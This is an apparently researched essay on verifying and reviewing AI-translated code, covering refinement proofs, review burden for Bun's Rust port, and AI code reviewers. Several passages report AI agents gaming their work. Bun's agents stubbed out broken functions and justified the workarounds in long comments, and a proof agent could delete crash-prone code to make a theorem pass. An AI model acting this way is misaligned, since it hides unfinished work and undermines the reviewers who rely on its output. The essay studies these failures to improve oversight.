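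The proof for the loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. Here, the invariant is that both programs hold the same sorted list and that, when the C index is *i*, the Rust code uses the pair that starts at *i* − 1. Both programs therefore compare the same two numbers, and either both stop with the same answer or both continue and the invariant is true again. This holds for any number of rounds, so the proof covers arrays of every length. If an array is too large for the stack, the C program has undefined behaviour, so there is nothing more to prove in that case.

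R2C2 uses AI agents for two of these steps. One agent decides which arguments correspond, in this case matching the C pointer and length to the single Rust slice. Conventional software then generates the theorem and the parts of the proof that are the same for every program. A second agent proves the rest, and it can edit its own proof files but not the theorem. Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, then checks the result, and the agent tries again if the kernel rejects it. R2C2 also checks that the agent hasn't added any assumptions or left gaps.

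### Results on 519 small programs

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on VERT's benchmark, using translations by one OpenAI model and proofs by another:

| Outcome | Translations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 486 | |
| Really wrong | 3 | Running out of memory (2), a string of over four billion characters (1) |
| False counterexample | 23 | Undefined behaviour in the C that the compiler had made defined |
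| No verdict | 7 | Features that R2C2 doesn't support, mostly recursive data structures |

VERT validated 158 of the same translations and RustAssure validated 147, both with weaker guarantees. Neither found a valid counterexample for any of the three wrong translations. VERT rejected the one that fails on enormous strings, but the input it gave as evidence was invalid.

The false counterexamples come from comparing compiled code. In one program, the C code computes `sum + 1` when `sum` is already the largest possible integer. C leaves this undefined, but Clang compiled it into an addition that wraps around, and the C program then allocated a two-gigabyte array. The Rust version tried to allocate far more and panicked. Kim and colleagues had to separate the real errors from the false ones by hand, which takes time, but false counterexamples don't cause a wrong translation to be accepted.

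Excluding the seven failures, a check took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The medians were lower, at 13 minutes and $1.09, because a few programs were slow and expensive. The most expensive program had three nested loops, and checking it took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. On the hardest programs, the model with the lowest price per token cost about $41 per proof, while a stronger model cost $27 because it needed fewer attempts or less text. The model with the lowest token price also failed to finish one proof within six hours.

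Because these programs are so short, Kim and colleagues also tried R2C2 on the reference code for the QOI image format, which is closer to real software. It has 312 lines of C and four functions, which read, decode, encode and write images. R2C2 proved the reading and writing functions correct, including the decoding and encoding functions they call. The two proofs took 12.6 and 7 hours.

Reading a file involves the outside world, so a proof can't simply compare results as it would for a calculation. R2C2 therefore records an event each time a program opens, reads or closes a file, and the two programs have to produce the same events. This is stricter than most users would want. If the C code reads a file in several pieces and the Rust code reads it all at once, the proof fails even though both get the same bytes. R2C2 also ignores the way C buffers files.

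### Heimdall and bugs in the original

Some real programs, such as eBPF programs, are small enough to check in full. They run inside the Linux kernel, where they filter network traffic, measure performance or enforce security rules. The kernel loads an eBPF program only after its own checker confirms that the program is memory-safe and will finish. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate such programs from C to Rust, then proves that the translation behaves the same as the original.

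Heimdall compares the two versions as eBPF bytecode, the form in which the kernel receives them. Like RustAssure, it uses symbolic execution, and a solver looks for any input that makes the return values, stored data or reported events differ. Because eBPF programs can't run indefinitely, symbolic execution can often cover all their paths. Heimdall proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent. For three others it proved equivalence for only some of the entry points, and the last three were too complex for symbolic execution.

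A mismatch doesn't show which version is at fault, so Heimdall uses a language model to decide. If the model attributes the mismatch to the translation, Heimdall repairs the translation. If the model attributes it to the C program, Heimdall stops and reports a bug. Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs in the C programs this way, and the developers have fixed eight. The ninth is in a project that has been inactive since 2021.

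The worst bug was in `filetop`, a tool that shows which files are in use. It copied 4,096 bytes for every filename, however short the name was, exposing up to 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory. That memory included addresses that Linux randomises to make attacks harder. Two other tools used `sizeof(&data)` instead of `sizeof(data)`. `sizeof(&data)` gives the size of an address, which is eight bytes, so both tools cut off command names after eight bytes.

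Heimdall proves equivalence only for executions that don't trigger failures such as the nine bugs. Strict equivalence would have required the Rust to repeat all nine, and the proofs would have treated them as correct. This restriction is sensible, but it makes part of the result depend on a language model's judgement about which version is wrong.

### Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs on a much larger scale, though for existing libraries rather than translations. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

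Nobody wrote specifications for these libraries, so Anthropic and Theorem used the libraries' fuzz harnesses, the short programs that pass a fuzzer's bytes to a library (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-QED*). Software turns each harness into a theorem stating that for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude writes the proof and Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. The system penalises patches and logs them for auditing, because an agent could otherwise remove any code that might crash.

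The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, a size fuzzers rarely reach. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. It says Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code meets the published standard for the format. This is a stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, since a program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers.

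Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. They illustrate this with a small library that reads data from a stream. Its reading function contains these lines:

```c
if (len > h->cap)
    len = h->cap;                    // should be h->cap - h->pos
memcpy(buf, h->data + h->pos, len);
```

Here `cap` is the size of the stream and `pos` is the current position. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts at position 40 and ends at 80, 16 bytes past the end of the stream. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, so the theorem about the harness is true even though the library still has a memory error.

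Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof would apply to every program that uses the library correctly. Soundness in Rust similarly concerns every possible caller. Such a proof might have exposed Bun's `PathString` fault before anyone wrote code that triggered it. These proofs are harder because they have to cover sequences of any length. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

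### Can proofs replace reading the code?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann thinks that they can. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Formal verification is rare because, for most software, proofs cost more than the bugs they would prevent.
2. Language models are learning to write proofs and will probably do so without human help within a few years.
3. Their mistakes in proofs are harmless because a proof checker rejects every invalid one.
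4. People still have to state what the code should do, but this is much easier than proving it.
5. People can therefore stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces.

The evidence on how much effort proofs take has become much stronger since Kleppmann wrote this in December 2025. The standard example of a laborious proof is the one for seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. It took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports using Claude to prove a compiler step correct in about four days, with 7,800 lines of proof. A comparable proof by hand had taken several months.

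People are still involved in most of this work. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used 1,595 agent sessions to verify parts of a decompression library, but humans controlled what the agents had to prove. Even in R2C2's largely automatic workflow, Kim and colleagues chose the permitted inputs for each program by hand.

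Kleppmann also seems to be right about the proof checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in the proof assistant Lean. More than 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two faults outside the proofs. One was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives, which accepted a false file size of several exabytes and ran out of memory.

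The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could write past the end of a tiny buffer. Proofs in Lean assume that the runtime is correct, so no proof about lean-zip could have caught this bug.

### Errors in the specification

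The step about specifications is the weakest part of the argument. The company Succinct tested this step on VEIL, a cryptographic method whose security depends on 30 pages of mathematics that nobody had peer-reviewed. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude wrote both the formal statements and the proofs in Lean. The proofs went well and exposed an error in the VEIL paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of privacy than one of its protocols provides. But the formal statements contained mistakes that were easy to miss.

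Claude repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", which can turn "for every lock there is a key that opens it" into "there is a key that opens every lock". It also gave the attackers in some definitions less information than real attackers would have, so a proof could have shown only that the system withstands these weaker attackers. Lean can't detect either mistake, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid.

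People found these errors by reading, and a full cryptographic protocol can require them to check a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct's staff spent one to two times as long on the whole exercise as on writing the paper, which is far less than the usual factor of ten but not negligible. Dalal recommends writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

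Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example of a worthless theorem. A model had to formalise the false claim that 3ˣ = 5 implies 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). It declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, which gives them a reason to stress how much expertise verification takes, but their example is easy to check.

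They also warn against proving things about a model's description of a program instead of the program itself. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements a well-known algorithm, it essentially reproduced the description in the original paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code.

Translation avoids most of these problems. The old program serves as the specification, and R2C2 gets its formal version of both programs from compilers, so no model has to describe them. A few choices still affect what the theorem means. If someone restricted the permitted inputs until none were left, R2C2's theorem would be as empty as the one about 3ˣ. An agent also matches up the two programs' arguments. If a translation swapped two arguments of the same type and the agent matched them in the swapped order, the proof could succeed even though existing callers would get wrong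 results.

Using the old program as the specification also makes its bugs count as correct, so the Linux camera code would pass a refinement proof even with its frame size of zero. An empty program could pass as a translation of Wallach's password check. A refinement proof can therefore replace comparing the old and new code, but someone still has to judge whether the old code was good.

### What a proof takes on trust

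Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what people think it means. The three large projects differ in what they trust:

| Project | What it proves | Main parts of the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | The Rust refines the C, in LLVM IR | Rocq's kernel, its models of LLVM IR, memory and library functions, and both compilers |
| Heimdall | The two versions are equivalent, in eBPF bytecode | The symbolic execution engine and the equivalence checker |
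| Anthropic and Theorem | One program never crashes, in RISC-V machine code | Rocq's kernel, the fuzz harness, and models of the processor and Linux |

For R2C2, the route from the old source to the program that runs has three steps, in which ⊑ means "refines":

- machine code from Rust ⊑ LLVM IR from Rust ⊑ LLVM IR from C ⊑ C source

R2C2 proves only the middle step. The first step holds if the Rust compiler has no bug that affects this program, and the last step holds if Clang has no such bug. Compiler bugs are probably a smaller risk than an error in a new translation, because compilers are among the most heavily used programs. The library models deserve more suspicion, because Kim and colleagues describe 49 Rust library functions and assume that the real functions match those descriptions. If the description of `sort` were wrong, R2C2 could prove an incorrect translation correct.

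A proof about the machine code doesn't depend on the compilers being correct. Anthropic and Theorem did this kind of proof for RISC-V processors, which have a fairly simple set of instructions but are much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. The method works for any language that compiles to machine code, so it could in principle cover the `unsafe` blocks in translated Rust.

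### From 300 lines to half a million

The largest C program that R2C2 has handled has 312 lines, while Bun had more than half a million lines of Zig. The amount of agent work isn't the main obstacle to proving a translation that large. The QOI proofs took just under four minutes per line. At that rate, a program the size of Bun would need about 34,000 hours of work, which 64 agents working in parallel could finish in three weeks. The real time would be longer, since the QOI proofs already took about twice as long per line as those for the small programs.

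The harder problem is that these tools can't yet describe what a program like Bun does. Bun runs many threads, communicates over networks and calls a JavaScript engine written in C++. R2C2 handles one public function at a time, and Anthropic and Theorem's model of Linux allows only one thread. Large projects also depend on outside libraries whose data types hide their contents. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, translated six such projects from Go to Rust and relied on differential testing. Even to compare two cryptographic keys, they first had to convert both to a shared format using only each library's public functions.

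Proofs of individual functions could still be useful, because they would cover the cases that Bun's tests missed. A proof about the filename list would have had to hold for any number of names, so it would have failed on the smaller block size. R2C2 also compiles Rust with optimisation on, as in a release build, so the missing call that broke hot reloading would have shown up as a difference between the two versions. But both functions depend on data that other parts of Bun change, and someone would first have to describe that data precisely enough for a proof.

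## How much code people can review

Proof tools can't yet handle a program like Bun, and its tests left gaps. The traditional safeguard is to have a person read the code. A reader can notice problems that tests and refinement proofs miss, such as a bug copied from the original program. But people haven't become much faster at reading code, even though agents now write it far faster than before.

### Reviewing a change and approving it

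Review burden is the number of human hours it takes to reach a stated level of confidence in a change. Approving the change is separate and can take seconds, as when Jarred Sumner merged the Rust port of Bun by pressing a button.

Approval is easy to confuse with review when a company counts approved changes. Microsoft promotes *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) with a picture labelled "nine engineers, 1,211 pull requests in a day". If the nine had to approve all of those themselves in an eight-hour day, each engineer would have about three and a half minutes per pull request, which is enough time to approve a change but rarely enough to review it.

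The definition includes a level of confidence because one reading doesn't find everything. Suppose a change has *L* lines, a reader covers *r* lines an hour, and *k* people each read all of it. If each reader independently finds a share *d* of the defects, then

- hours = *k* × *L* / *r*
- share of defects found = 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ

If one reader found 60% of the defects (*d* = 60%), two would find 84% and three would find 94%. A team that wants to find 90% would therefore need three readers. In practice the second and third readers help less than this, because people tend to overlook the same difficult errors.

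### The arithmetic for Bun

The port added 1,009,257 lines of Rust in one merge, according to kiriz in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them once, or about fourteen months of 40-hour weeks with no holidays. At 200 lines an hour, it would take about 5,000 hours, or almost two and a half years.

Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to do the port by hand, or about 6,000 hours. Reading the agents' version once would therefore take between 40% and 85% as long as writing it by hand. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, that reading would cost $250,000 to $500,000, compared with $165,000 for using the model.

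Both reading speeds are assumptions. They allow nine or eighteen seconds per line, which is more than a closing bracket or a blank line needs. But anyone checking a translation also has to read the original. Adding Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig raises the total to about 3,900 to 7,700 hours, though a reviewer who already knows some of the Zig would need less time.

Some errors also take much longer than eighteen seconds to see because, as in several of Bun's regressions, the difference is in another file or a library's documentation. This is one reason to expect people to miss a larger share of the defects in larger changes. Someone reviewing a million lines may read the code that uses a constant weeks after reading the line that sets it.

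Some targets are too fast for engineers to read all the code. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen quotes a Microsoft job advertisement that gave the company's aim as "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". To read everything in a working month of about 160 hours, that engineer would have to read 6,250 lines an hour, or almost two a second. Van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a multi-million-line codebase in months. Bun's port has since shown that one engineer can get a million lines written and past the tests in under two weeks, but the objection still applies to understanding the resulting code.

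The limit matters for smaller projects too. Anthropic reports in a guide to large migrations that individual developers there moved ten packages, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages within a month. At the assumed speeds, one person can read 32,000 to 64,000 lines in a working month, which is enough to read the smallest packages in full but not the largest.

### What Bun's author read

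Jarred Sumner himself asks how anyone reviews a change that adds a million lines. He relied on the test suite and on reviewing agents, and when something went wrong, he corrected the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

He focused his own reading on the instructions. Before the agents translated all the files, he read the porting guide, which maps Zig patterns to Rust ones, and a table of lifetimes for each field of each data structure. During the port, he read the agents' output for signs of trouble and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies between the Zig and the Rust and enforcing the guide and the table. Finally, he read what he describes as a lot of the code, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

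He doesn't say how much code he read, but it can't have been a large part of the port. Even if he had read for 16 hours on each of the eleven days, he would have covered only 35,000 to 70,000 lines, or at most 7%. Unless his colleagues read a great deal that he doesn't mention, more than nine-tenths of the code was merged without anyone reading it carefully.

Sumner argues that anyone who understands the old Zig will understand the new Rust, and gives a function from Bun's JavaScript parser as an example. It decides what to do when two declarations use the same name. Without the parameter for TypeScript, the two versions begin like this:

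```zig
pub fn canMergeSymbols(scope: *Scope,
    existing: Symbol.Kind, new: Symbol.Kind) SymbolMergeResult
```

```rust
pub fn can_merge_symbol_kinds(scope_kind: Kind,
    existing: symbol::Kind, new: symbol::Kind) -> SymbolMergeResult
```

In the part that Sumner prints, the conditions and even the comments match, so the example mostly supports him. But the Zig function receives the whole scope (the region of the program in which a name is valid), while the Rust function receives only the kind of scope. This is harmless if the function needs nothing else about the scope, but to check that, a reviewer has to read the rest of the function and the code that calls it.

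### The critics

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to Bun shipping "all the million lines of unreviewed code". In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for the Rust one. He argues that projects remove bugs mainly by spending engineers' time on them, and names the database TigerBeetle as a Zig project that does. Kelley is hardly neutral, since Bun had just abandoned his language after years of worsening relations, but his question about the tests is fair.

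akitaonrails (2026), in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written*, defends the port as disciplined engineering. The post points to the written guides, the trial on three files, the reviewing agents and the corrections to the process. These are real precautions, and "unreviewed" is wrong if it means that nothing checked the code, because two reviewing agents looked at every line of the first draft. It is roughly right if it means review by people. A good procedure makes human reading less necessary, but it isn't a substitute for knowing how much reading took place.

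Kelley also complains about "abuse of assertions" in Bun's old Zig code. He gives no examples, but the hot-reloading regression began with a necessary call inside an assertion. Someone who had checked the Zig for such code before the port could have moved the call out and avoided the regression. That suggests spending some of the review time on the Zig source, which has about half as many lines as the merge added.

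Two days after the merge, Liu (2026) raised a different problem on a personal website. Liu argued that no human has fully read the port's 6,755 commits (Sumner counts 6,778), so an engineer tracking down a strange concurrency bug six months later will be working on a system that nobody has ever really understood. This concern holds for the finished code, although nobody needs to read the commits themselves, since many of them only repair earlier ones. When people write a program, at least one person understands each part at the time.

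Sumner's best reply is that the Rust keeps the structure of the Zig, so the team's knowledge carries over. That is convincing for people who worked on the Zig version, but the similarity won't help new employees who never knew it. The more the code moves towards natural Rust, as Sumner plans, the less the similarity will help the old team either. If agents make those changes too and people read only a small part of them, Liu's worry will become more serious.

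### GitHub's gradual port

GitHub more slowly migrated a program of similar size, the Copilot runtime, which manages sessions, runs tools and calls the models for its AI coding assistant. Products such as Visual Studio use the runtime. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how it became 800,000 lines of production Rust. As with Bun, this account comes from a company that sells the tool used for the migration.

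Porting the runtime from TypeScript to Rust took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in model fees, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). Toub replaced the TypeScript piece by piece in 128 pull requests. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team kept shipping releases in the meantime. It could do this because TypeScript running on Node.js can call Rust code through an interface called N-API, so the half-finished port still worked as one program.

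Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, adds that the existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout. Toub divided the work among agent sessions, each with its own branch and its own copy of the files. The part that coordinates user sessions took 15 agent sessions. In Bun's case, up to 16 agents shared each copy, and about two minutes into the full run they were disturbing one another's uncommitted work, so Sumner had to forbid most version-control commands. Separate branches avoid this interference and give a human reviewer a self-contained piece of work, though someone then has to combine the pieces.

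GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work. Downie also credits other engineers with helping on interoperability and builds. Even so, Jovanović says that no human read all 800,000 lines.

The average pull request added around 6,250 lines, assuming that the final code is roughly what the 128 changes added. That is 16 to 31 hours of reading, so these weren't small changes by ordinary standards. But the schedule made a full reading at least conceivable, as a comparison with Bun and with the much smaller port in the web browser Ladybird shows:

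| Port | Lines of Rust | Hours to read once | Duration | Full-time readers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird | 25,000 | 63 to 125 | 2 weeks | 1 to 2 |
| Copilot runtime | 800,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 14.5 weeks | 4 to 7 |
| Bun | 1,009,257 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 11 days | 40 to 80 |

Employing four to seven engineers only to read code would be expensive, but a company of GitHub's size could afford it. No team could reasonably have read code as fast as Bun's agents wrote it. It is harder to tell whether the slower pace led to fewer mistakes. Downie's account is favourable and mentions no regressions, whereas Sumner reports how many Bun had and explains four of them in detail.

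### Ways to reduce the reading

A translation that keeps the source's structure is quicker to check because each function has an obvious counterpart. Sumner chose this approach for Bun, and as a result the Rust code has thousands of unsafe blocks and still looks like Zig. He couldn't keep the structure everywhere, though. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, but he wanted about 100 Rust packages so that the Rust code would compile faster. Rust doesn't let packages depend on each other in a circle, so the agents had to move some of the code. Reviewers can't compare the moved parts just by opening two files side by side.

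Splitting the work into small changes lets a reviewer judge each piece while the rest of the program is known to work, and reject one piece without losing the others, though it doesn't reduce the number of lines. It also requires temporary code to join the old and new parts, which someone has to write, review and eventually delete. Sumner rejected a gradual port for this reason, based on his experience of translating part of the build tool esbuild from Go to Zig by hand. A port can also have many commits and still include large changes. Bun's port averaged about 150 lines per commit, but kiriz found that the agents committed early drafts in batches of 12 to 90 files.

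Reviewers can also read the riskiest code first. About 27,000 lines of Bun's Rust are inside unsafe blocks, and one person could read those in 68 to 135 hours. Reading selectively is more reasonable in Rust than it was in Zig because the Rust compiler settles most questions about when safe code frees memory, provided the unsafe code it relies on is sound.

But a ranking only helps with the risk it measures. A reviewer who looked only inside unsafe blocks could have missed the `PathString` fault, and would probably have missed all four regressions that Sumner explains.

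Random sampling is the only one of these methods that can estimate how many defects are in the code that nobody reads. Bun's port can be divided into about 20,000 blocks of 50 lines, and reading 300 of them, picked at random, takes 38 to 75 hours. If the reader finds no defects, then by the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs, fewer than 1% of all blocks, or 200, are likely to contain a defect that this reader would recognise. If the reader recognises only half of the defects, the limit rises to 2%, or 400 blocks.

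A sample is very good at revealing common mistakes but poor at finding rare ones. If the agents had mistranslated some pattern in 2% of the blocks, there would be a 99.8% chance of finding at least one case among the 300. If Bun's 19 known regressions were in 19 different blocks, the chance that the sample includes even one of them would be about 25%. To raise that to 95%, someone would have to read almost 15% of the port, which would take 370 to 740 hours, and they would still have to recognise the error.

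Two people reading the same sample can estimate how many defects they missed. Suppose one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second reader found half of the first reader's defects, so the second reader's 10 are presumably half of all the defects, which makes 20 in total. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, since both readers will have found the easy ones. Sumner's reading can't support this calculation because he doesn't describe choosing the code at random or report how many errors he found.

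Reviewing the translation rules instead of the output saves the most work. A few hours of work on the porting guide can affect every file, and correcting one bad rule can prevent hundreds of errors. When Bun's agents replaced broken functions with stubs and defended their workarounds in long comments, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

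With a rule-based transpiler this would be nearly enough, since the software applies each rule the same way every time. A language model may apply a rule in one file but not in the next. Bun's agents, for example, made a prescribed fix in only three of four similar functions. Someone therefore still has to check that the agents followed the rules, and a random sample works well for this because it quickly shows whether violations are common.

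### Rules on AI-written contributions

Companies that port their own code can decide how much of it their agents write, but open-source maintainers have less control because anyone can send them a change. At the peak of Bun's port, each agent wrote about 1,200 lines an hour. At that rate, a stranger running one agent for an hour could give a maintainer, who may be a volunteer, three to six hours of reading.

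Zig doesn't accept AI-written contributions. Willison reported in April 2026 that its rules forbid using language models for pull requests, bug reports and comments on the bug tracker, even to translate a comment into English. People who don't write English can post in their own language and leave the translation to the reader. Willison considers this one of the strictest policies of any major open-source project.

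Kelley writes that after Anthropic bought Bun, the connection between Claude, Bun and Zig brought a surge of careless contributions from people with no other involvement in the project. A ban on AI-written contributions saves the maintainers time because they can close one as soon as they recognise where it came from, without checking whether it is correct. However, they also lose the good AI-written changes.

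The ban also depends on recognising AI-written work. Kelley, quoted by Willison, compares such work to the smell of smoke on a smoker, which is obvious to everyone else. Careless contributions are probably that easy to spot, but a change that someone has read, tested and rewritten before submitting is less likely to be. However, such a change also takes up less of the maintainers' time.

Bun, by contrast, has its own agents propose changes. People can easily review the 15 or so parser fixes that had come from fuzzing by July, but the agents' thousands of other proposals are harder to review.

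## Review by other AI models

When AI agents write more code than people can read, other agents can review it. Bun's port from Zig to Rust depended on this kind of review. The main doubt about it is that the reviewers ran on the same model that wrote the code, so they may have missed that model's mistakes. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much AI reviewers miss and how often they miss the same things.

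### One writer, two reviewers and a fixer

In adversarial review, a separate model session has only one task, which is to find reasons why a change is wrong. Jarred Sumner ran almost the whole port as repetitions of one loop:

1. One agent writes the code.
2. Two other agents, in separate sessions, look for faults in it.
3. A fourth agent applies the corrections.

Each agent either wrote code or reviewed it, never both. The agents went through this loop of writing and review to translate each file, then to fix compiler errors, and then to repair failing tests.

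The reviewers had two documents to check the code against. One was the porting guide, about 600 lines long, which came out of Sumner's three-hour conversation with Claude. Gergely quotes some of its rules in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI*. One bans Rust's `async` functions, so that the code keeps using callbacks as the Zig version did. Another lets agents rearrange code to satisfy the borrow checker if they leave a note saying so, but forbids them to use raw pointers just to avoid compiler errors.

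The other document was a table of lifetimes. Zig code doesn't specify how long each piece of data has to live, so agents traced how the program used each field of every data structure and proposed a Rust lifetime for it. Two reviewers checked each proposal. A further round of review removed contradictions between the table and the guide.

Sumner then tried the loop on three of the 1,448 files. This small trial could show whether the instructions made sense, but not what would happen when 64 agents followed them at once, and the full run went wrong within two minutes.

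From then on, Sumner corrected the instructions instead of the code, which makes sense in a project this large because a mistake in one file probably occurs in many others.

### What the reviewers caught and missed

Sumner's best example is his rule against workarounds that need a paragraph-long comment, which ended the agents' stubs within a few hours. Two reviewers were already reading every change when the stubs first appeared, but don't seem to have stopped them. A person noticed the pattern and wrote the rule, and the reviewers then enforced it across the codebase.

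A one-sentence instruction also made a large difference in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026). Dong told an AI reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, and the number of faulty programs it flagged rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. It also flagged more correct programs, although that increase could be due to chance.

At least 19 regressions got past both Bun's AI reviewers and its tests. Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers caught, so their miss rate is unknown. The tests also found many faults that the reviewers had missed. Two reviewers had read every line of the first draft, but 972 test files still failed when the port first ran on Bun's test servers. Sumner had forbidden the agents to run Rust's build tool while they wrote that draft because it was too slow, so the reviewers had to judge the code by reading it.

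The loop, as Sumner describes it, also lets the fourth agent's corrections into the codebase without review. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured how much damage corrections can do. They gave models 116 programming problems and had a second session review each draft and return a final version, without running any code. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed drafts by Claude Opus 4.7, it repaired three failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Claude's reviews of its own drafts repaired three and broke three. Bun's tests, which ran later, would have caught many such errors, but not all.

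### The case for separate sessions

Sumner separates the roles because human programmers want to merge the changes they write, and he thinks Claude behaves the same way.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) measured how ten models rated actions and outputs, including code and pull requests. The models gave better ratings when the work appeared in the conversation as their own. The effect was strongest for work the model had just produced and much weaker or absent for work by other models or people. A new session removes the conversation, so it should also remove most of the bias.

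A model might still recognise its own code in a new session and favour it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests this risk is small. The models in that study identified code mainly by surface features such as its length, and the one clear case of a model preferring its own solutions did not hold up.

Starting a new session may not help a model find many more errors in its own work. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then reviewed them in either the original session or a new one. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, the new session scored 28.6% and the original 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because only the original session included the request that had produced the text.

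Using separate sessions to write and review code takes little effort and is worthwhile. But it only helps with faults that the model can recognise and tends to excuse. If the model lacks the knowledge that `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds, a new session won't supply it.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

In *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, Liu calls the process a closed loop in which Claude both wrote and reviewed the code. According to Liu, two bots had approved the pull request, one running Claude and the other from CodeRabbit, while the only human reviewer listed had not yet responded.

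The objection can be made exact. Suppose each reviewer misses a given fault with probability *m*, and their misses have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that they miss faults independently, and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. Both miss a fault with probability

- *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss a fault, and the second is how much shared blind spots increase that chance. With *m* = 0.3, independent reviewers both miss 9% of faults. This rises to 19.5% at *r* = 0.5 and to 30% at *r* = 1, which is as many as one reviewer would miss alone.

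The formula also gives the second reviewer's miss rate on the faults that matter most, which are those the first reviewer missed. An independent second reviewer would miss 30% of these faults, and one with *r* = 0.5 would miss 65%.

Shared training is only one reason AI models miss the same faults. Some faults are hard for any reader to see. Bun's reviewers also worked from the same two documents as the writer, so an error in the porting guide would have misled all of them, even if different companies had trained them.

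Programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs, whether people or AI agents write them. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

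Much of this came from one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is very large, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in three programming languages.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

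*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on the kind of code that most needs review, using 90 AI-written changes to the web framework Django that had all passed the benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed the changes and could run code.

The reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and the effort setting. Higher effort improved the reviews. Opus, the strongest of the three models, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. A high-effort Opus review cost about 12 cents. If one change in six is wrong, accepting only the changes that Opus approves at high effort raises the share of correct changes from 83% to 91%.

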